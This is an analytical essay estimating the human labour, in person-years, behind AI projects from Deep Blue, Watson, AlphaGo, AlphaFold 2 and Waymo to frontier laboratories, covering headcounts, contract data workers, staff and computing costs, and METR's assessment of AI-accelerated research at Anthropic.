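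The effort on the Human Brain Project was uneven. In 2014 its leaders dropped cognitive neuroscience from the core plan, and hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising how they ran the project. Mediators then recommended a new management structure, and the project turned increasingly towards building shared data and software for brain researchers. Each institution had an average of five or fewer scientists on the project, and many of them had their own questions to pursue, so it was closer to a programme of separate projects than to a single sustained effort.

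Its total also overlaps with Blue Brain's because some people at EPFL worked on brain simulation for both, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

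## Company projects with one goal: chess, quiz shows, Go, proteins and driving

The Human Brain Project spread its scientists widely, but companies have more often paid a small group to work full time on one task with a clear test of success, such as beating the world chess champion. The labour in these projects is easier to count because most of the staff had one employer and one job. The harder part is deciding how much earlier and outside work to include.

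### Deep Blue, from one student to a world champion

On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue won a six-game match against the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. It searched through sequences of possible moves and replies, scored the resulting positions, and played the move that led to the best score against good replies. The scoring rule, called the evaluation function, contained its chess knowledge, including factors such as how exposed a king is. Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the special chips that did most of the searching and scoring. His paper *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a machine with 480 of these chips, which together examined about 200 million positions a second.

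The smallest reasonable count covers only the core team at IBM. The Computer History Museum's photograph caption *The core Deep Blue team* (1997) names three people: Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joe Hoane. Campbell worked mainly on the evaluation function, and Hoane programmed the search. An archived encyclopedia entry, *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, dates Hsu and Campbell's arrival at IBM to autumn 1989. Their fellow student Thomas Anantharaman followed but soon left for Wall Street, and Hoane joined the team. If Anantharaman and Hoane between them filled one programmer's post for seven years, the core team supplied about 22 person-years, including 7.6 each from Hsu and Campbell.

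This leaves out the four years before IBM. The project began in 1985 with one student at Carnegie Mellon, according to Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The best-known chess machine at the time was Belle, from Bell Laboratories, which needed several circuit boards to generate its moves. In *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (Spicer, 2005), Hsu explained how he realised that the same design would fit on a single chip. He gave himself six months to build the chip because Belle's two makers had built their whole machine in that time.

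Anantharaman wrote a program for the chip, and the students had seven weeks to get their first machine, ChipTest, ready for a tournament in 1986. It won half its games that year and won the tournament a year later. Hsu's adviser found about $5,000 for a successor, Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster under normal tournament conditions.

The students kept no record of their hours. Campbell told Spicer (2006), in *Oral History of Murray Campbell*, that no faculty member took part and that the students scrounged parts from around the department. It was a side project for Campbell, whose doctorate was on something else, but Hsu's thesis was partly about the machine. If Hsu spent three-quarters of his time on it for four years, Anantharaman half his time for three years, Campbell a quarter of his time for three years, and other students a combined nine months,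 the total is 6 person-years.

Making the chips adds little to the total. Hsu spent about three years designing the IBM chip and then revised it for the 1997 match, but his row in the count already includes that work, so only the factory labour remains to be added. Each chip was 1.4 centimetres square, so a silicon wafer 15 centimetres across would hold about 66 of them. If half worked, 480 chips would need 15 wafers. Two person-years is a generous allowance for several production runs and the circuit boards.

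The chess advisers add even less, a little over one person-year if three of the four worked two months each. The fourth, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, joined full time in August 1996, nine months before the rematch. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a magazine article from summer 1997, names the other three, whom IBM engaged later.

The largest addition is the rest of IBM's team. A second caption, the Computer History Museum's *IBM Deep Blue Team* (1997), lists six people, including the engineer Jerry Brody, who had joined in 1990, and the manager, C. J. Tan. Tan also had other projects, so the count below treats the manager's post as 30 per cent of a full-time job.

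| Who counts | Calculation | Person-years | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core team at IBM, 1989–97 | 7.6 + 7.6 + 7 | 22 | 22 |
| Student machines, 1985–89 | 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 | 6 | 28 |
| Making chips and boards | Allowance | 2 | 30 |
| Grandmasters | 0.75 + 3 × 0.17 | 1 | 31 |
| Engineer and managers | 7 + 7.6 × 0.3 | 9 | 40 |

Using the wider count therefore nearly doubles the total, from 22 to 40 person-years, though even 40 is far less than Cyc or CALO received. A reasonable range for the whole project is 30 to 50 person-years.

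An interview with the Deep Blue team provides a check on the first two rows. Horgan's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* records the interview, which took place three weeks after Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in February 1996. Hoane said that Kasparov had been playing chess for about 28 years and that the team's own total was about 25, so the human effort on the two sides was the same "in a sense". The count for the core team and the students up to that match is 24 person-years. Hoane was making a debating point and may have added up the years differently, but the two totals are close enough to grade those rows as cross-checked. The wider total is inferred.

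The time people spent is a poor guide to how much their contributions mattered. Benjamin spent his days playing against the machine, taking back moves until he found one that exposed a weakness. Chess books advise putting a rook on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns in the way. Benjamin explained that it can be better to line up pieces behind a closed file and open it at the best moment. Hsu added a bonus for this to the revised chip. In the second game of the rematch, Deep Blue used this tactic and kept Kasparov on the defensive until he lost. In 1996 Campbell had told Horgan that the team could probably win with ten grandmasters for two years, or 20 person-years of chess advice, along with the biggest machines and hundreds of millions of dollars. The team won with about one person-year of advice.

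None of these rows includes the work on Belle or on the IBM supercomputer that held the chips. The supercomputer was a commercial product that IBM would have developed anyway. Leaving out Belle is harder to justify, because Hsu called his first chip "almost identical" to it in architecture. But if two people really did build Belle in six months, including it would add only one person-year, even though its design may have saved Hsu's project years of work.

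### Watson: a larger team for a messier game

IBM's next public contest was *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz with clues full of puns and indirect references. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, dates its feasibility study to the end of 2006 and its victory over two human champions to 14 January 2011. The team began with about a dozen scientists and grew to 25. If it grew steadily over four years, it averaged 18.5 people, for a total of 74 person-years.

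*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper, gives almost the same figure. It describes a core team of about 20 people working for about three years, or 60 person-years, with some months left before the match. The two accounts have the same lead author, so the core total of about 75 person-years is graded as single-source.

The 2010 paper has 12 authors and thanks another 49 people at IBM and several universities. If 25 of these 61 people were the core team and the other 36 gave a quarter of their time for three years, those 36 add 27 person-years, for a total of about 100. EBSCO's reference entry on Ferrucci puts the project's cost at about $30 million, which would pay for 120 person-years at $250,000 each. Some of that money presumably went on computers, since the team ran more than 5,500 experiments averaging 2,000 processor-hours each. A reasonable range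 is 75 to 120 person-years, but everything above the core team's share is inferred.

Watson also shows that earlier work can contribute little to a new project. Four people at IBM had spent six years, or 24 person-years, on an earlier question-answering program called PIQUANT. It ranked among the best systems in a government-run evaluation, but when the Watson team tried it on 500 *Jeopardy!* clues, it got 13 per cent right. After many months of trying to adapt it and other published methods, the team replaced nearly everything. Watson's total excludes PIQUANT's 24 person-years because its builders were working towards a different test, although at least two of them later worked on Watson.

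The new design, DeepQA, generated several hundred possible answers to each clue. More than 100 techniques then looked for evidence and scored each one. One technique might compare dates, and another might check whether the answer was the right type of thing. A program trained on old clues learned how much weight to give each score, and Watson pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

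This design let the project make good use of more people. A researcher could write a new scoring technique without consulting the people who wrote the others, and training determined how much weight it received. That made the work more like Brooks's cotton picking than most programming is. Ferrucci also moved the people who wrote the techniques into one room without cubicles, where they could hear each other's work. A few could not get used to the arrangement and left.

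The quiz also gave the team a precise target. From nearly 2,000 past games, the team found that winners typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. At the end of 2008, when Watson answered the 70 per cent of clues it was most confident about, it got about 70 per cent of them right. By 2010 it got about 85 per cent right when answering the same share. The team could therefore tell whether an idea had helped without waiting for a televised match.

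### AlphaGo and the limits of an author list

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, began work on AlphaGo that year. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has too many possible moves for Deep Blue's kind of search, so AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. One network was trained on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players to suggest plausible moves, then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate which side would win from a given position.

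AlphaGo has no staffing history like Watson's, so the estimate has to start from the team's 2016 paper in *Nature*, which has 20 authors. Twenty people working for two years would have supplied 20 person-years at half time or 40 at full time, but this range is inferred. Work through May 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, might add another 15 to 20 person-years.

The author list is an even weaker guide to person-years for AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2 compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms and predicts the position of each atom. DeepMind tested it in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, in which groups predict structures that laboratories have determined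 but not yet published. In November 2020 the organisers announced that AlphaFold 2 had a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, close to what laboratory methods achieve.

The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 has 34 authors. DeepMind's first AlphaFold had won the previous contest in December 2018, and the team then replaced most of its design, so the new version took about two years. Multiplying 34 by two gives 68 person-years, which is almost certainly too high. The paper lists 19 authors as equal contributors, including Demis Hassabis, who was running the company at the time. He, David Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu are also listed on the AlphaGo paper, and all three had many other projects to oversee. Equal credit describes the value of people's contributions rather than the hours they worked.

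The list also doesn't show when anyone joined. If the other 18 equal contributors worked full time for an average of 18 months, and the remaining 16 authors gave a quarter of their time for two years, the total is 27 + 8, or 35 person-years. Different guesses about when people joined could easily put the total between 25 and 70, so the estimate is graded as inferred. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind began in 2016, probably took another 20 to 30 person-years. A count of the whole AlphaFold effort up to 2020 should include it, because the same group made it with the same aim.

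Both figures are small compared with the work that produced AlphaFold 2's training data, which neither paper's author list covers. AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and had about 170,000 by 2020. Scientists all over the world determined these structures one by one, for instance by growing crystals of a protein and measuring how they scatter X-rays. A common estimate of the cost of repeating this work is $100,000 per structure, or $17 billion in all. At $200,000 per person-year, that is 85,000 person-years. Even a tenth of that would be more than a hundred times the labour that went into AlphaFold 2 itself.

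AlphaFold's effort is best given as two separate figures, 25 to 70 person-years for the project and tens of thousands for the archive of protein structures it was trained on. Adding them together would make the total useless, since the scientists who determined the structures were studying their own proteins, and many had retired before DeepMind existed. Leaving out the archive without comment would be just as misleading, because no team of 34 could have trained AlphaFold 2 on the few hundred structures available in 1990.

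### Waymo, where the boundary is the whole company

Waymo has the opposite problem. Its total is enormous, and much of it went on things other than building an AI system.

Waymo started in January 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, with the narrow goal of driving ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. About 15 engineers, some of them veterans of DARPA's driverless-car races, achieved this in less than two years. That is at most 30 person-years, about as much as AlphaGo received. But Waymo did not open a driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. A taxi service is harder than a demonstration, which can choose its roads and try again after a failure. A taxi has to succeed on nearly every trip, even when it meets roadworks, ambulances or passengers who leave a door open.

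In February 2026, Waymo announced $16 billion in new investment at a valuation of $126 billion. It was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas at the time. Waymo does not regularly publish its headcount, but in early 2023 it cut 209 jobs, or 8 per cent of its staff, which implies that it had about 2,600 employees beforehand. The other staff numbers in this table, including the 3,000 for 2026, are rough guesses.

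| Period | Assumed staff, start to end | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–14 | 15 to 200 | 650 |
| 2015–17 | 200 to 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 2018–22 | 1,000 to 2,600 | 9,000 |
| 2023–26 | 2,600 to 3,000 | 11,200 |
| **Total** | | **22,650** |

Most of these inputs are guesses, so the range is wide, perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years by the end of 2026, and the estimate is graded "inferred". About nine-tenths of the labour came after 2017, so errors in the early staff numbers barely affect the total.

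The total includes people who design sensors, run the fleet, deal with regulators and sell the service, as well as those who write and train the driving software. If half of it went to research and engineering, that would be 7,500 to 15,000 person-years, but nobody outside the company can say whether half is right. The total excludes workers at the firms that build the cars and at the contractors that clean and charge them, because they are not on Waymo's payroll.

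Waymo's funding does not help narrow the estimate. The $16 billion it raised in 2026 alone would pay for 40,000 person-years even at $400,000 each, well above the estimate for the company's entire history. But much of that money will buy vehicles and computers, and investors provided it for future work.

### Why small teams were enough

| Project | Period | Core team | Result | Person-years | Evidence |
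|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1985–May 1997 | 1, then 3; 6 in the wider team by 1997 | Beat Kasparov | 30–50 | Core and students cross-checked, rest inferred |
| Watson | Late 2006–January 2011 | 12, growing to 25 | Beat two *Jeopardy!* champions | 75–120 | Core single-source, rest inferred |
| AlphaGo | 2014–March 2016 | Up to 20 | Beat Lee Sedol | 20–40 | Inferred |
| AlphaFold 2 | December 2018–November 2020 | Up to 34 | Near-laboratory accuracy at CASP | 25–70 | Inferred |
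| Waymo | 2009–2026 | 15, growing to about 3,000 | Driverless taxis in six areas | 15,000–30,000 | Inferred |

Each of the first four projects took less than half the 310 person-years that went into Soar, and their results are far better known. This is partly because others had already defined success. Chess, Go and *Jeopardy!* have rules and scores, and CASP had been grading protein predictions for a quarter of a century. A team that can measure its progress every week finds out early which ideas to drop, but Soar's builders had no comparable way to score progress toward a general mind.

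The other part is that each project built on other people's work. Hsu drew on Belle's design, and AlphaGo used many games by strong players. Watson used encyclopedias, dictionaries and databases that others had compiled, and AlphaFold 2 used the Protein Data Bank. AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 also relied on computers that did in weeks what no staff could have done by hand.

A narrow goal and good earlier work to build on were not enough. While Hsu was working on his chip, a rival group at Carnegie Mellon was building a chess machine called Hitech. A professor led the group, which had a head start of several years and a similar number of people. Hitech used a separate chip for each of the 64 squares of the board, which made it hard to enlarge. Campbell, who worked on both machines, told Spicer that it eventually became clear that the students' design was leading to better results. The table cannot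 show how often a small team with a clear goal succeeds, because its five projects were chosen for their famous results, which left out projects like Hitech.

Success at a narrow task is also hard to carry over to a wider one. After the quiz, Ferrucci kept his team together to work on medical diagnosis, with a system that would discuss possible explanations with a doctor and show its evidence. The team no longer had thousands of old questions with agreed answers, or a single opponent to beat. IBM put far more money and staff into health care than it had put into *Jeopardy!*, but after years of disappointing results it sold much of that business in 2022.

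## Frontier laboratories: staff, computing power and AI labour

Frontier laboratories are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Unlike the Deep Blue and Watson teams, they have no single contest to win, and many of their staff sell and support products. Three of the largest are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. By the end of 2026, the three will have used roughly 43,000 person-years in total, more than 60 per cent of them in 2025 and 2026.

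That total reflects the effort less well than the totals for Cyc or Deep Blue do. The laboratories spend more on computers than on people, and AI systems now do part of the research. Headcounts also leave out the contract workers who write and grade training data.

### Headcounts since founding

Anthropic's staffing is the easiest to reconstruct because the company had to disclose it before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, lists about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

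Revenue figures provide a third headcount estimate, for September 2025. Anthropic reported revenue of $1.4 million per employee for the 12 months to that September. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives its revenue as $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and $1.38 billion in the third quarter. Dividing this nine-month total by $1.4 million gives about 1,800 people. Including the last quarter of 2024 would raise the estimate slightly, to perhaps 1,900.

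This works only if Anthropic divided by its staff at the end of the year, not its average staff. The 2026 figures suggest it did. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, or $6.3 million for each of 5,300 people, already close to the $6.6 million Anthropic reported for twelve months. Dividing by the average staff would have given more than $9 million.

Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, reports that Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025, up 471 per cent since 2022, which implies about 190 people in 2022. The 2025 figure can only be right for the first months of that year. Contrary Research also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year. His figure is consistent with the filing, although both come from the company.

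OpenAI's staff numbers come from scattered press reports and remarks by its staff. It began in December 2015 with about ten people and had roughly 120 in early 2020, 375 in January 2023 and about 770 that November. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, recalled that it grew from just over 1,000 people in mid-2024 to more than 3,000 a year later. The table below uses guesses of 4,000 for the end of 2025 and 7,000 for the end of 2026.

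Google DeepMind's staff is the hardest of the three to estimate. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and had perhaps 75 people when Google bought it. Its British accounts list about 400 staff in 2016 and 700 in 2017, but they leave out people whom Google employs in other countries. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and it later moved product teams into the combined laboratory. The table uses rough guesses of 2,600 people at the end of 2023, 4,500 a year later, 6,500 at the end of 2025 and 7,500 at the end of 2026.

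Each entry in the table is a company's average number of staff for the year, which equals the person-years it used.

| Year | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–13 (total) | – | 120 | – |
| 2014 | – | 110 | – |
| 2015 | – | 200 | – |
| 2016 | 30 | 330 | – |
| 2017 | 60 | 550 | – |
| 2018 | 90 | 780 | – |
| 2019 | 110 | 930 | – |
| 2020 | 140 | 1,050 | – |
| 2021 | 190 | 1,150 | 25 |
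| 2022 | 300 | 1,350 | 120 |
| 2023 | 570 | 2,050 | 250 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 3,550 | 620 |
| 2025 | 3,000 | 5,500 | 1,600 |
| 2026 | 5,500 | 7,000 | 4,300 |
| **Total** | **11,390** | **24,670** | **6,915** |

Part of Google DeepMind's growth in 2023 came from the merger with Google Brain, whose staff already worked on AI at Google, so the merger raised Google DeepMind's count without increasing the total labour spent on AI. Brain's own work from 2011 to 2023 might come to another 2,000 to 4,000 person-years. Leaving that work out of a history of language models is hard to justify, because researchers at Google, many of them in Brain, designed the transformer, the type of neural network that nearly all these models use.

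### Researchers and other staff

None of these totals separates the people who build models from other staff. This matters more than it did five years ago because the laboratories have become large businesses. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September 2026. A company needs many sales, support and legal staff to serve that many large customers.

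A reasonable guess is that researchers and engineers made up 80 per cent of staff at OpenAI and Anthropic until 2023, 60 per cent in 2024 and half in 2025 and 2026. That gives 3,600 technical person-years for Anthropic. A share of 40 per cent in 2025 and 2026 would give about 3,000, and 65 per cent would give about 4,500. Google DeepMind sells less directly to customers, so 80 per cent is more plausible throughout. But many of its researchers work on proteins, weather forecasting or robotics, so its technical total covers much more than general-purpose models.

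| Laboratory | All staff (person-years) | Likely range | Researchers and engineers | Evidence for all staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11,400 | 9,000–14,000 | 6,300 | Inferred |
| Google DeepMind | 24,700 | 17,000–32,000 | 19,700 | Inferred |
| Anthropic | 6,900 | 6,000–8,000 | 3,600 | Single source |

All the figures for researchers and engineers are inferred.

### GPT-4's contributor list

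A company total covers many models and products, so the best available evidence for a single model is usually a list of contributors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, credits about 280 people and groups them by the work they did, such as training the model, testing it or preparing it for release.

The list of GPT-4 contributors doesn't give hours or dates. OpenAI said it had spent two years rebuilding its training software. It finished the main training run in August 2022, then spent about six months adjusting the model's behaviour. Some people on the list probably worked on GPT-4 for the whole two years, while others may have spent a few weeks testing it or writing about its risks.

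| Assumption | Calculation | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 280 × 1 year × 0.25 | 70 |
| Central | 280 × 1.5 years × 0.5 | 210 |
| High | 280 × 2 years × 0.75 | 420 |
| Everyone full time throughout | 280 × 2 years × 1 | 560 |

GPT-4 cannot have taken the 560 person-years in the last row, because OpenAI used about 540 in total over the two years before the model's release. Even 420 would have been nearly four-fifths of the company's work, at a time when OpenAI was also building an image generator and a programming assistant and launching ChatGPT. A range of 100 to 300 person-years is more believable, and the estimate is graded as inferred.

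GPT-4 also built on OpenAI's earlier language models, which many of the same people had made with the same aim. The rule used for CALO would count that work. It cannot be separated reliably from the company's other research, but the company's total gives an upper limit. From its founding to the release of GPT-4, OpenAI used only about 1,000 person-years, including its work on robots and video games, compared with about 1,600 for Cyc by the end of 2022.

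Contributor lists have since become less useful for estimating labour because they have grown so long. The paper on GPT-3, GPT-4's predecessor, had 31 authors in 2020. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models has more than 3,000, over half of the laboratory's assumed average staff that year. If each spent half their time on the models for a year, the total would be over 1,500 person-years. For a list that long, a fifth of their time is equally plausible, which would make the total over 600.

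The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a better list in its report on DeepSeek-V3, a language model from December 2024. The list names about 200 contributors, grouped under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, and marks those who have since left. An estimator can therefore separate the technical staff from the rest.

### Contract data workers

Most laboratories outsource much of their data work. For the InstructGPT models that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests for the models to imitate, then ranked several of the models' answers to the same request. A second network learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI trained the models to produce answers that this network scored highly. The contractors would not appear in a count of OpenAI's employees.

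Spending is a poor measure of this labour unless the hourly rate is known. *TIME* magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired Sama, an outsourcing company, to have workers in Kenya label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to train a filter to detect them. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, of which the workers received less than $2. The two companies ended the work early, and OpenAI put its value at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or 6.7 person-years. Using CALO's loaded cost of $200,000 per person-year would give three-quarters of a person-year, one-ninth as much.

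OpenAI's contractors soon outnumbered its employees. The news site Semafor reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had taken on about 1,000 contractors in six months, 60 per cent to label data and the rest to write programs its models could learn from. If all of them worked half time for a year, they would have supplied 500 person-years, compared with 300 from OpenAI's staff in 2022.

The work has since moved towards specialists, such as doctors and lawyers who write difficult questions and grade the answers. Mercor, a company that recruits them for AI laboratories, said in October 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 people a total of $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That is about 17,600 hours a day, which amounts to about 2,500 person-years annually if the daily figure applies only to working days, or about 3,600 if it applies to every day. Either total is roughly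 a tenth of the headcount, because the average contractor worked far less than full time.

Mercor, a recruiting company, therefore supplied about as much labour in a year as OpenAI's whole staff did in 2025, though its contractors worked for several laboratories. Mercor has large competitors, so data work for the whole industry probably comes to many thousands of person-years a year. Nobody has published enough to divide this labour between the laboratories. It belongs on a separate line in each laboratory's record, marked as unknown but large. Leaving it out distorts comparisons with Cyc, whose total includes the people who wrote down its knowledge.

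### What staff and computers cost

Staff at frontier laboratories have become much more expensive. In 2016 DeepMind's accounts showed staff costs of $138 million for about 400 people, or $345,000 each. Ingham (2026) reports in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards.

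Anthropic's cost per person-year is also far above the historical level. The company spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. It had an estimated average of 3,400 staff over those six months, which is 1,700 person-years at about $1.85 million each. This assumes that its staff grew at a steady percentage rate from September 2025 to the end of that year, and by equal numbers each month after that.

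| Workers | Cost per person-year |
|---|---|
| Sama's data workers, 2021–22 | $22,500 |
| Mercor's specialists, 2025 (pay only) | $153,000 |
| DeepMind staff, 2016 | $345,000 |
| Anthropic staff, first half of 2026 | $1.85 million |
| OpenAI's British staff, 2025 | About $3 million |

The budget method that worked for CALO fails when costs differ this much. Dividing Anthropic's personnel costs by $200,000 would give 15,800 person-years in six months, nine times the number its staff could have worked. Most of the error comes from share awards. Their recorded cost depends heavily on the shares' value, so the same year of work can cost several times as much when investors value the company more highly.

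Anthropic's cash pay in the first half of 2026 was between about $510 million and $1.05 billion, or $300,000 to $620,000 per person-year. According to EconoTimes, personnel costs rose by 486 per cent from the first half of 2025, which implies that they were about $540 million in that period. Anthropic attributed $1.9 billion of the rise to share awards and $510 million to cash pay. The lower limit assumes that none of the original $540 million was cash, and the upper limit assumes that all of it was.

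The proportion of a laboratory's spending that goes to staff also depends on whether share awards are counted. In 2024 Epoch AI studied the cost of developing four large language models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. It attributed 29 to 49 per cent of the cost to research and development staff, 47 to 67 per cent to computing hardware, and the remainder to energy. Without share awards, staff accounted for 19 to 33 per cent. Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

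In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times as much as on personnel. These figures do not isolate the cost of developing models, because some of the computers were answering customers' requests and some of the staff worked in sales. The next table shows the result if half of the computing went to development.

| What counts | Staff ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Staff share |
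|---|---|---|---|
| All personnel costs, all computing | 3.15 | 8.95 | 26% |
| All personnel costs, half the computing | 3.15 | 4.47 | 41% |
| Cash pay only, all computing | 0.51–1.05 | 8.95 | 5–11% |
| Cash pay only, half the computing | 0.51–1.05 | 4.47 | 10–19% |

If half is about right, the staff's share of cash spending has fallen by nearly half since Epoch AI's study, but their share may not have fallen at all when share awards are included. Labour has shrunk much more relative to computing when the two are measured in working time and calculations. A dollar spent on Anthropic's staff in 2026 bought less than a fifth of the working time that a dollar bought at DeepMind ten years earlier, while a dollar spent on chips bought many more calculations.

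Anthropic spent about $5.3 million on computing and infrastructure for every person-year its staff worked in the first half of 2026. Hsu and his fellow students built Deep Thought with about $5,000 from his adviser. A figure of six person-years is accurate for the students' chess machines and covers most of what went into them. The same figure for Anthropic in 2026 would leave out about $32 million of spending on computing and infrastructure.

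Spending on computing is likely to grow further relative to spending on staff. Rijo reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That is about 140 times its annual personnel costs at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic can withdraw from some of the contracts. Tully counted $630 billion in the seven contracts detailed in the original filing, about 70 per cent of which the company cannot cancel.

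Dollars are also an imperfect measure of computing, because its price varies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computers it had rented at short notice. It said these cost significantly more than comparable computers under its long-term contracts. A better record of a laboratory's effort would give person-years alongside the amount of computing used for research, measured in calculations or chip-hours.

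### Research by AI systems

All the estimates so far assume that people do the work, but at frontier laboratories AI systems now write most of the code, run experiments and analyse the results. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

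Person-years leave out work done by AI systems, and this work is difficult to convert into human terms. The systems' running time is a poor measure because a program can do a task in minutes that would take an engineer a day, and many copies can run at once. An estimate of how long people would have taken to do the same work would include a great deal that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as a tenth version of a chart.

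The amount of code is a tempting measure because companies can count it easily. Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that a large rise in the code each person produces implies a much smaller rise in research. Researchers also have to choose what to try, wait for experiments and interpret the results. If writing code takes a share *s* of their time and AI makes it *k* times faster, their overall output rises by a factor of

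1 / [(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*]

For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, output rises by a factor of 1.8. Even if coding took no time, output would only double. The formula assumes that AI speeds up nothing else, which is becoming less true and makes the result too low. It also assumes that every extra program is as useful as the earlier ones, which makes the result too high. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling and his conclusion.

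Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and objected to the company's use of a staff survey about its models, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power used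 for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment.

The assessment itself took about half a person-year. That figure understates the work because METR also used Anthropic's models, which Anthropic provided for free, mostly to analyse data. The assessment set out to study this same problem.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

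The result depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR's possible explanations for the lower figure are that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the tests also have clear answers, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that progress on them may not carry over to messier work.

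According to Lorica, METR's staff were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The 80 per cent estimate is the most important number for counting labour, but also the least certain, because it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

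Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the matter.

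The redactions also affected what Anthropic told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty, but a factor of 2 was close to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

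In the amended filing of 2 November, three days before METR published its findings, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, Rijo reports. On 10 November it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models.

### When output per person doubles

Suppose that 1,000 researchers work for three years, and that in the third year AI doubles what each of them gets done. The company has used 3,000 person-years of human labour, but it would have needed 4,000 to produce the same output with the tools of the first year.

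An adjusted total multiplies each year's labour by its output per person:

*E*ₐ = Σ *E*(*t*) × *a*(*t*)

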